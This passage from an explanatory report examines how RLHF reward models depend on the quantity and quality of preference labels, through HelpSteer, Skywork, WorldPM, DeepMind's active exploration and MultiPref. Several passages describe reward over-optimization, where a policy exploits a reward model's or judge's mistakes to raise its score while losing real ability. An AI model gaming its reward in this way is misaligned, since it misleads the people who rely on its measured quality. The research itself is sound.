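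These conditions favoured the method. Pan and colleagues used another reward model's predictions to decide which labels to corrupt, so the error rates depended on the text in a learnable way. They treated the dataset's original labels as clean. A real project would have to pay for trusted labels (1,500 for a dataset of 30,000) and make sure they cover the same kinds of answers as the rest. Nobody has yet shown that the gains extend to pairwise comparisons, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

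Projects without trusted labels can instead discard suspicious ones. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose two answers had similar scores. This improved the policy when the noise was concentrated on such pairs, even though the best results came from discarding over half the data. It did not help with random flips, which are equally common among pairs with very different scores. They chose which pairs to remove using the true scores, which no real project has.

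Pan and colleagues ran their audit to motivate SelectiveRM, which drops labels that conflict with the labels on similar texts. On HelpSteer it raised R² from 0.09 to 0.31 without any trusted labels, but the developer must choose what share of labels to drop, ideally the true noise rate. The method assumes that correct labels are consistent across similar texts and wrong ones are not. This assumption fails when annotators all make the same kind of error, such as favouring flattery, because the correct labels are then the ones that conflict with those on similar texts.

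## HelpSteer and Skywork: thousands of checked labels or millions of filtered ones

Several of the noise corrections above depend on a small set of trusted labels, which two open projects obtained in different ways. Nvidia paid for several judgements on each of about 10,000 pairs and discarded the ones that conflicted. Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, gathered 40 million existing pairs and used a much smaller set of human-checked labels to decide which to keep.

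### Several annotators for every pair

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Most prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale, rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three's helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

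The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. It then dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining ratings were more than 2 points apart. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations.

HelpSteer2 therefore took more work than its number of pairs suggests. Three annotators rated each of the 10,681 pairs, which makes about 32,000 annotations, and if half of those collected were thrown away, the project paid for roughly 64,000. Each annotation consisted of ten ratings. Anthropic's crowdworkers made about 160,000 simpler choices for HH-RLHF, so HelpSteer2 has about one-fifteenth as many pairs but, by this estimate, took about 40% as many annotations.

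The annotators also chose between the two answers and explained why. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these choices a few months later. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The guidelines put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers were otherwise equal, annotators were to pick the shorter one, which works against the usual preference for longer answers.

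The team again kept the three closest votes and dropped pairs where those votes spanned more than 2 points. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. The team also removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

### How much agreement the filter creates

Nvidia measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

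| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, first collected | 0.465 |
| After clearer instructions, quality checks and keeping the closest three | 0.706 |
| After dropping pairs with a wide spread | 0.791 |
| Preference choices, before filtering | 0.489 |
| After keeping the closest three and dropping wide spreads | 0.843 |
| After also dropping near-ties | 0.878 |

The last figure looks like excellent agreement, but random votes would produce almost the same number. Suppose three annotators each pick one of the six options by rolling a die. Their kappa is 0. Now keep only the pairs on which the three votes lie within 2 points of each other and don't average out to a near-tie. The surviving votes all lie on the same side of zero, so two votes on the same pair differ by 1.33 on average after squaring. Two votes from different pairs differ by 9.33. Weighted kappa is 1 minus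 the ratio of these two numbers:

1 − 1.33 / 9.33 = 0.86

(Some software counts the step from −1 to 1 as one point instead of two, which gives 0.77.)

With three random votes per pair, the spread rule would remove 72% of the pairs, which would reveal the guessing. With five, it would remove none, because at least three votes must fall on the same side, and votes on the same side are never more than 2 points apart. Random votes would then reach a kappa close to 0.9 even though the rule removed no pairs.

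Nvidia's annotators clearly agreed more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.489 before any filtering. This is a better measure of the annotators than the 0.878, which covers only the votes that survived filtering and would be high for almost any group. The rise from 0.465 to 0.706 in agreement on helpfulness ratings is harder to interpret, because clearer instructions and the selection of the closest ratings both contributed. The same people's unfiltered choices on the same answers had a kappa of only 0.489, which suggests that selection accounts for much of the rise.

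Filtering can also hide real disagreement. If five people vote 2, 2, 3, −2 and −3, the filter keeps the three closest votes, 2, 2 and 3, and the dataset records a clear preference even though two of the five strongly preferred the other answer.

To test whether the filter improved the labels as training data, Wang and colleagues trained the same reward model with and without it. The model trained on filtered data scored 93.7% on RewardBench. Putting back the pairs with a wide spread lowered the score to 92.7%, and also using every vote instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3%. The gain from filtering is modest. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so chance could move such a score by about half a point either way, and the team used RewardBench scores to pick the best version of each model. OpenAI had found no benefit from filtering in 2020, but it was mostly filtering single labels and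 couldn't see which votes conflicted.

### What a few thousand pairs achieved

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF. Cleaner labels are one possible reason for the gap. Others are that HelpSteer2's answers came from newer and better models, and that its five ratings per answer carry more information than a single choice between two answers.

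The ranking also depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues separately reported results on an optional part of RewardBench, which uses test pairs from older preference datasets. The order reversed there, with 66.5% for HelpSteer2 and 68.8% for HH-RLHF.

The preference choices raised the main score further. Nvidia first trained a Llama 3.1 model to predict helpfulness ratings, then trained it on the 7,000 or so pairs with a new loss:

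loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference was. A strong preference counts as if the pair appeared three times in the data. Meta had instead put its margin inside the formula. If the reward model scores a much better answer 1 point higher, Meta's version gives a loss of 2.13 and Nvidia's gives 0.94. Models trained from scratch scored 91.5% with Meta's margin or the ordinary loss, and 92.7% with Nvidia's version. Starting from the helpfulness model and, as a final step, pushing the weights further in the direction training had moved them raised the score to 94.1%. That was the best of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. Within a year, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 96.4%.

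The policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which GPT-4 judges the answers, depended heavily on the training algorithm. The starting policy scored 55.7. Training it directly on the pairs with DPO gave 52.9 at best. With the new reward model, PPO gave 58.6 and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave 85.0. A developer who had tried only DPO could have concluded that 7,000 pairs were too few.

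Skywork later included HelpSteer2 in its first preference dataset, and its second project started from that dataset. Nvidia kept using RLHF after rewards for checkable answers in maths and code became common. *Nemotron-Cascade* used RLHF as the first stage of reinforcement learning and found that it improved reasoning too, partly because answers became less wordy.

### Specialists and 40,000 pairs

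HelpSteer2 left out code and languages other than English because its annotators couldn't judge them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added both, using more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Specialists who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and the rest had to be fluent in one of 13 languages. They could search the web but not ask a language model. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, of which 18,638 are general, 8,857 code, 8,063 multilingual and 4,918 science.

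Nvidia again kept the closest three votes and dropped pairs with a wide spread, but this time it left out near-ties only when training reward models. With near-ties included, weighted kappa was 0.890 overall and 0.857 for the multilingual pairs. The language specialists, who came from a different company, gave milder judgements, most often near zero, while the other groups tended to call one answer clearly better. Kappa falls when labels are bunched together, even if annotators are just as close to one another, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the specialists agreed less. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, two votes on the same pair were typically about as far apart in the multilingual group as in the general one.

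Nvidia trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on two harder benchmarks. RM-Bench checks whether a reward model prefers a correct answer even when the wrong one is longer or better formatted. JudgeBench uses questions with right and wrong answers in areas such as maths and coding.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
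| HelpSteer3, science only | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5% | 68.9% |

Training on the science pairs alone worked as well as training on the full dataset, which is about eight times as large. Adding the multilingual pairs to the English ones made the reward model worse on both tests, probably because length relates to preference differently in the two groups. When both answers were short, the English and multilingual models each picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's only to 78%. Combining data with conflicting preferences can produce a worse reward model than using one part alone, even if annotators within each part agree closely.

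### How Skywork extended human judgements

Skywork's 40 million pairs came from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of them, and many labels came from models as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the team sorted them in two stages. The first stage ran eight times:

1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and a short guideline for judging this particular pair.
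2. Annotators check a selection of pairs and correct these descriptions. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final choice themselves. Their choices are the "gold" labels.
3. The team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, the "silver" labels, and tests it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, a search finds up to eight similar pairs that nobody has checked. If the model is right but unsure, the search finds fewer. A correct choice made with 70% confidence brings in three.
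5. Several language models label the new pairs. Each sees similar gold pairs, with the annotators' choices, as examples. The models vote, and their labels join the silver set for the next round.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. In the second, the team trained another reward model on gold labels alone and used it to check the remaining tens of millions. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage model or the language-model judges, which left about 26 million pairs.

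Annotators therefore settled a small number of cases, and models applied those decisions to similar ones. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels would have cost between $8,000 and about $80,000. Some of the authors labelled pairs without pay, which kept the cost down.

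To test the language models' labels, the team had them judge gold pairs again:

| Who labelled | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The best combination matched the gold labels more often than unaided people did, but it had an advantage because annotators had used language models to make those labels. This is a minor problem for objective pairs, where a search or a program can check the answer. For subjective pairs, the 84% agreement may mainly show that the models had learned this small team's habits.

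The same goes for any bias the annotators shared. If they preferred confident answers, their examples would lead the language models to label such answers as better, and the gold reward model would keep the pairs that matched this preference. The team also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any that an annotator couldn't decide on. It acknowledges that its protocol may miss minority preferences.

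### Which part of the curation helped

Skywork ran its main ablations on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs made the reward model no better than one trained on the 80,000-pair starting set. Adding curated pairs kept raising scores, with the largest gains in the second stage, which had most of the data. In the final training run, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model passed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after only 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the collection.

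Another experiment covered a single round of the first stage. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with language models that saw none.

The score rose by only 0.4 points when annotators saw just the conversation and the two answers. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had the descriptions and guidelines, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Most of the benefit of human curation in this project came from giving people better instructions and the means to check facts.

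The team also took the 14 million rejected pairs, reversed the labels that its method judged wrong, and added them to the training data. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the reversed labels must originally have been wrong by the benchmarks' standard, though the team did not check them by hand.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University trained models on a very large set of real human choices that no annotator had checked. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the preferred one. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers tracked their errors on other test sets as the training data grew.

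They sorted the results into three kinds:

- On adversarial tests, where the wrong answer is well written but contains an error or misses the question, models of every size improved steadily with more data.
- On objective tests, such as maths, code and factual knowledge, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
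- On subjective tests, with labels from Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4, more data brought no improvement at any size. (Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models.)

The researchers suspect that style is part of the reason. Longer answers tend to win votes on StackExchange, and the models learned this first. Very early in training, they got 82% of pairs right when the longer answer had won and 57% when the shorter one had. Further training raised the 57% without lowering the 82%, so the models came to rely less on length. Relying less on length lowers the score on a test set whose annotators favour long answers.

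This can't be the whole explanation. Correcting for style changed the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 results a good deal but barely affected those on HelpSteer2, which still didn't improve with more data. Forum voters and chatbot annotators may want different things. Skywork's results also suggest that the plateau isn't a general limit on learning subjective preferences. Its best model without the reversed pairs predicted 77.3% of the choices in a Chatbot Arena test set, compared with 64.2% for the strongest earlier open reward model.

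Training a reward model on forum votes before careful labels improved its accuracy. On a maths test, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 69.9%, or 77.2% with forum training first. A model trained on 800,000 other pairs without the forum data scored 79.4%, so forum training closed about three-quarters of the gap between HelpSteer2 alone and the larger dataset. Forum training usually helped less when the second step used the 800,000 pairs instead of HelpSteer2.

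### Does quality replace quantity?

The strongest evidence that it does comes from comparing datasets of very different sizes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained the same reward model on dozens of public datasets, one at a time. Training on HelpSteer3's 40,000 or so pairs gave an average score of 68.2 over seven benchmarks, close to the 68.7 from a collection of about 700,000. Training on all the datasets together gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset. But HelpSteer2 gave only 63.6, so careful labels did not fully make up for the limits of a small, general dataset.

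Skywork's results suggest that checked labels make large amounts of data usable rather than replace the need for them. Scores kept rising through millions of pairs, when they should have levelled off after a few hundred thousand good ones if quality simply replaced quantity. The human-checked labels had to come first, because language models on their own added almost nothing.

WorldPM complicates this, because its 15 million pairs had no human check and still improved results on two of the three kinds of test. The source of the labels may explain the difference. A StackExchange score combines votes from many readers who share fairly stable voting habits, so random errors partly cancel. Skywork's uncurated pool mixed more than 40 sources with different standards, much as Nvidia's combined dataset mixed two attitudes to length. Model size may also matter, since Skywork trained models of at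 most 8 billion parameters and WorldPM's clearest gains on objective tests came at 72 billion.

For a developer with no preference labels, the evidence supports paying first for a modest set of carefully checked ones, made by annotators who have clear guidelines and time to look things up. Millions more pairs are worth adding if they come from one consistent source or if the developer can use the checked labels to filter them.

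### What benchmark scores can settle

Nearly all of these comparisons use benchmarks, which have labels of their own. When Nvidia's model led RewardBench with 94.1%, Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model still scored higher on one difficult part, by 91.4% to 85.7%. Wang and colleagues found that the two models were within about 2 points of each other on the subsets of that part labelled by people, but Nvidia's was 11 to 19 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included GPT-4 judgements and Nvidia's didn't, so the benchmark partly measured agreement with GPT-4.

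Human labels cause the same problem. In Skywork's comparison of public datasets, 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena gave the best score on a test made from Chatbot Arena votes, but one of the worst on RM-Bench. Nvidia's code specialists were told to value comments and good style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts. Those labels may still suit someone who has to maintain the code.

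A benchmark with verifiable answers can show that a reward model has become better at spotting mistakes. It can't show whose taste the model should follow, and even a good score on correctness may not carry over to the policy. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting policy, which scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, with three reward models:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
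|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Earlier model from HelpSteer2 | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual one had little relevant training for a test made up largely of coding problems in English. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and a reward model that does not favour long, heavily formatted answers may train a policy to produce answers that GPT-4 rates lower.

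## Google DeepMind's efficient exploration: 20,000 labels against 200,000

A reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how good the policy will be, so deciding how many labels to buy requires measuring the policy itself. With human annotators, that would mean training many policies on datasets of different sizes and paying people to judge each one. Researchers have mostly avoided this expense by using a large reward model, called the gold model, to supply the labels and evaluate the policy, as in one of the label-noise experiments above. The policy learns from a smaller reward model trained on those labels.

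In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind used this kind of set-up to test whether a project that chose its comparisons well would need only a tenth of the labels.

### How policy quality grows with the number of labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, in place of human labelers. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons labeled this way. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size learned almost nothing. The average loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.684, so the models lacked data rather than training time. These labels contained no noise, because the answer with the higher gold-model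 score was always labeled as preferred, so the minimum is presumably larger with human labels.

More comparisons also made the reward model harder to exploit. For best-of-N, the gold score followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

gold score = d · (α − β · d)

The score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls as the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Larger datasets raised gold scores and reduced this over-optimization, but α and β changed too irregularly for the team to express the gain as a function of the number of labels.

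Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a formula that works, at least for simulated labels. With M comparisons, the best achievable gain in gold score is roughly

gain = a + b · √(log M)

They varied M from 600 to 300,000, took labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and tried best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. By this formula, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels adds about a third as much as going from 600 to 300,000.

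The square root of a logarithm comes from picking the best of many answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, which limits how good an answer the labels can identify. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the answers' quality. It therefore doesn't cover methods that use earlier labels to choose the next pair, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

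A more pessimistic result comes from Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, which the DeepMind team cites as evidence that much more preference data brings insignificant gains. The experiment in question used more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy, with no new preference labels. The policy's reward kept rising, but its scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly and then levelled off. (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) even found that performance fell when more newly collected prompts went into training.)

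The plateau therefore shows the limits of a fixed reward model. RLHF with four sampled answers per prompt raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 using a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and to 53.5 using a 32-billion-parameter one. When Hou and colleagues gave the reward model more data, using 11,000 maths questions with known answers, it kept improving. Adding questions helped more than adding answers to the same questions.

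### Four ways to spend the same labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four procedures for training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, one of Google's open models. Each procedure drew prompts in batches of 64 from a pool of 200,000 and collected one choice per prompt.

| Procedure | Answers compared | Updates to the reward model and policy |
|---|---|---|
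| Offline | Two random answers from the starting policy | Full training after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest policy | Full retraining after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | Two random answers from the current policy | Small adjustment after every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The most informative pair among sixteen answers from the current policy | Small adjustment after every 64 choices |

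The periodic procedure resembles Meta's successive batches for Llama 2. Over 200,000 choices, the periodic procedure retrains the models about eight times, while the online procedure adjusts them about 3,100 times. Retraining from scratch that often would take far too much computation, so the online procedure makes small changes to the existing models.

There was already a theoretical reason to expect frequent updates to help. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold score by

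β · d · log k

On this estimate, the gain from using eight rounds instead of one is three times the gain from using two instead of one. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must stop holding when the rounds become very short.

### The small constant that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get suddenly worse. A developer can go back to a policy from before the collapse or lower the learning rate, but in DeepMind's tests both remedies gave up some performance. The team instead added a small positive constant, ε, to the signal that trains the policy. For an answer A compared with an answer B, the signal is

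P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

A positive signal makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating answer B. Without the constant ε, A gets a signal of 0.20 and B gets −0.20. If ε were 0.02, A would get 0.22 and B would get −0.18, and two equally good answers would each get 0.02 instead of 0.

Asghari and colleagues show that this "affirmative nudge" prevents the collapse, but they don't explain why. One plausible reason is that making an answer less likely moves its probability to other text, some of which the reward model was never trained to score. The nudge partly offsets this by favouring text the policy already generates.

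The algorithm also has a KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions instead of the starting model. The policy can therefore move far from the starting model, as long as it does so gradually.

### Choosing the pair on which the reward heads disagree

When a reward model gives an answer a 50% chance of beating another, it may have learned that the two answers are equally good, or it may not have learned which is better. A new label is of much use only in the second case, and a single prediction doesn't show which case applies.

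The information-directed procedure does so with 100 extra reward heads, small networks that share one language model and each output a score. Each head sums the outputs of a network trained on the labels and a fixed random network. The random networks make the heads' scores differ at first, and training brings the scores closer together on the kinds of answers that have been labeled. The extra heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

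For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Every head predicts the probability that the first answer in a pair would win, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the heads' predictions vary most. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, the average is the same but the variance is 0. The first pair is more useful to label because the result would show which heads were closer to the truth, whereas the heads all made the same prediction for the second.

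In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Another prompt asks why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933. The least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences. In the most informative pair, both answers gave the same reason, but one supported it with a list of background points and the other with quotations from the article. A label on that pair would mostly show which kind of support the rater prefers.

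The team generated these examples with the heads' initial weights, before any training on labels. The examples show the method avoiding near-duplicates from the start, but not how its choices change as the heads learn.

The method can also choose only from the answers that the policy happens to write. If a very good kind of answer appears once in a thousand attempts, sixteen attempts have less than a 2% chance of including one. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address this by adding a bonus to the policy's training objective for answers unlike those in earlier comparisons. The bonus keeps the policy from abandoning a promising kind of answer after a few unlucky labels.

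### Where the tenfold saving came from

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed policy had the same win rate against the starting policy as the offline policy had with 200,000. At Lambert's estimate of $5 to $20 per human label, collecting 180,000 fewer labels would save $0.9 million to $3.6 million, minus the cost of generating and scoring many more answers.

Choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of this saving, because the periodic and online procedures, which compared random pairs, also did much better than offline training. *LIONs* (2024) had already found a large benefit from fresh answers alone. It trained a policy on 10,000 offline pairs, then on 10,000 pairs of the policy's own new answers. The result was comparable to training on 100,000 offline pairs, five times as many as the two stages used together.

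The procedures also differed in how they trained the policy between labels. Offline training used two random answers per prompt. The online procedures also used the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen answers, and trained on a second, unlabeled batch of prompts. Offline training could have done the same without more labels, so some of the tenfold reduction in labels may come from using the reward model more intensively. The team tuned each procedure separately, so it may have tried this for offline training and found no benefit, but the paper includes no such test.

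### The projected thousandfold saving

The paper's most striking claim is that the saving grows with the number of labels, so that one million choices would do the work of a billion offline ones. To project this, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each procedure's win rate after n choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the curve reaches a 50% win rate, and b determines how quickly losses shrink as labels are added. If b is 0.1, for example, each doubling of the labels removes about 7% of the remaining losses.

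Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that match n information-directed ones. This number is proportional to n^(b₁/b₂), where b₁ is the exponent of the information-directed curve and b₂ is the exponent of the offline curve. Going from 20,000 to one million information-directed labels is a 50-fold increase. For the saving to grow from 10-fold to 1,000-fold over that range, the matching number of offline labels must grow 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to one billion. The ratio b₁/b₂ must therefore be log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2.

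The projection is very sensitive to this ratio:

| b₁/b₂ | Saving at one million labels, starting from 10-fold at 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 71-fold |
| 2.0 | 500-fold |
| 2.2 | about 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | about 3,500-fold |

The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times the number of labels collected in the experiment. The formula assumes both policies would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels would match the information-directed policy, and the saving would have no finite value. If the information-directed policy levels off first, perhaps because a 9-billion-parameter model can only improve so much, the saving would stop growing.

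Measuring savings in labels can also exaggerate an improvement in quality, because quality rises slowly with more data. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, going from one million labels to one billion would raise the gold score by less than going from 600 to 300,000. The tenfold saving at 20,000 choices was measured, but the thousandfold figure is better read as a hypothesis about the shape of two curves.

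### One simulated rater, who also judged the result

The experiment used simulated choices instead of human ones. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored the answers, and the researchers drew each choice at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores.

The labels therefore contained only noise that averages out with more data. The simulated rater often picked the worse of two similar answers, but it never got tired or misunderstood the instructions, and there were no other raters to disagree with it. When real annotators want different things, a single choice is weaker evidence of what most of them would prefer, so an informative pair may need several labels.

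The same simulator then scored the trained policies on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate was the average probability it assigned to choosing the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's. If the simulator overrated long answers, a policy that learned to write them would have counted as better. A procedure that learns a rater's preferences from a tenth of the labels presumably also needs only a tenth as many to learn the rater's mistakes.

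*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a win rate can be. Policies trained to satisfy a small, weak reward model often won more than 90% of comparisons when the same model was the judge, yet some lost over ten percentage points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Policies trained with stronger judges had lower win rates and kept more of their abilities.

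DeepMind's simulator was much stronger than that weak judge, and its developers had trained it on real human feedback. It is also far larger than the policy, so Asghari and colleagues argue that its choices are complex enough that the results will probably carry over to people. That complexity makes it less likely that the policy merely learned a simple trick. In one example from the paper, the offline policy gets a problem about walking speeds wrong and the information-directed policy solves it. But the paper gives no benchmark scores or human judgements, so it's unclear how much of the measured gain people would notice.

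### Tests with human labels

Researchers can test active selection without collecting new labels by using a dataset that people have already labelled. They hide the labels, let an algorithm choose which to reveal, and train a reward model on those. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) did this with OpenAI's summary comparisons. At each step the algorithm was given 16 random comparisons and picked one, until it had 4,096 labels. Picking the comparison on which several reward models disagreed most was no better than picking at random.

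Picking the comparisons for which a single model's predicted preference was closest to 50% didn't help either. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends these near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Gleave and Irving suspect that people often chose almost at random on such pairs in their data, so the model learned little from the labels.

To find out why disagreement had failed too, they trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. The correlation between the reward models' disagreement and their actual error was at most 0.36. All the reward models had started from the same pretrained language model, and the researchers suspected this made them too similar. DeepMind's 100 heads also share a language model, but their fixed random networks are meant to keep them different.

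*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) had more success in a later replay test. Its method combined uncertainty with a preference for varied prompts, to avoid repeatedly selecting similar ones. On two human-labelled datasets, it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels, a reduction by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. That is well short of DeepMind's tenfold reduction, but replay may understate what active selection can do, because the algorithm can't get labels for new answers. These tests also measured reward models, whereas DeepMind measured policies.

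Results with AI labels are mixed as well. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports strong results from fewer annotations, using a method that updates its estimates of answer quality as labels arrive. Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and their method took about 20 times as long per training cycle. It first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Since a model's predictions on such pairs can have high confidence, this result is weak evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement.

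Earlier projects also collected labels from people during training, but without selecting questions in this way. In Anthropic's comparison of equal-sized datasets, labels on newer policies' answers gave better results. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting labels during training mattered for summarization but not for simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a given style. They scheduled three-quarters of the remaining labels for the first half of training and paused training whenever the annotators fell behind. With human annotators, DeepMind's procedure would have to wait for labels on each batch of 64 questions before continuing, which would leave little time to check the annotators' work.

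A direct test would have one group of annotators label the pairs that the heads disagree on and another group label random pairs from an otherwise identical policy. Other people would then judge both results. At Lambert's prices, 20,000 labels from each group would cost $200,000 to $800,000 in total.

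## MultiPref: the same comparisons judged by crowdworkers and experts

MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison, so a project deciding whom to hire can use the dataset to see how much that choice matters. Most datasets can't be used this way because they contain only one label per pair or a combined one.

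MultiPref uses "expert" loosely. According to Zhang and colleagues, the project recruited all 189 annotators through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, and judged their expertise by their education, such as whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. HelpSteer3 set stricter requirements for its specialists.

### How often the groups disagreed

Miranda and colleagues assumed that annotators within each group would not differ from one another. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Labels could be A, B or a tie, so some of these disagreements were only between a preference and a tie. But if annotators had used the three labels equally often, guessing would have produced 33% agreement, and the experts' 49.9% would be a kappa of only about 0.25.

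The experts don't seem to have been much more consistent than the crowdworkers. Both groups were unanimous on 2,885 comparisons, or 27.6% of the dataset, so the crowdworkers agreed with each other on about 55% of the comparisons where the experts agreed. The comparisons where the experts agreed were probably easier than average, so the crowdworkers' overall rate would be somewhat lower and close to the experts' own.

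Each group had two annotators, so a split left no majority. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two annotators within each group agreed. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these comparisons and gave different labels on 23.6%, which includes cases where one group chose an answer and the other called a tie. On the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits.

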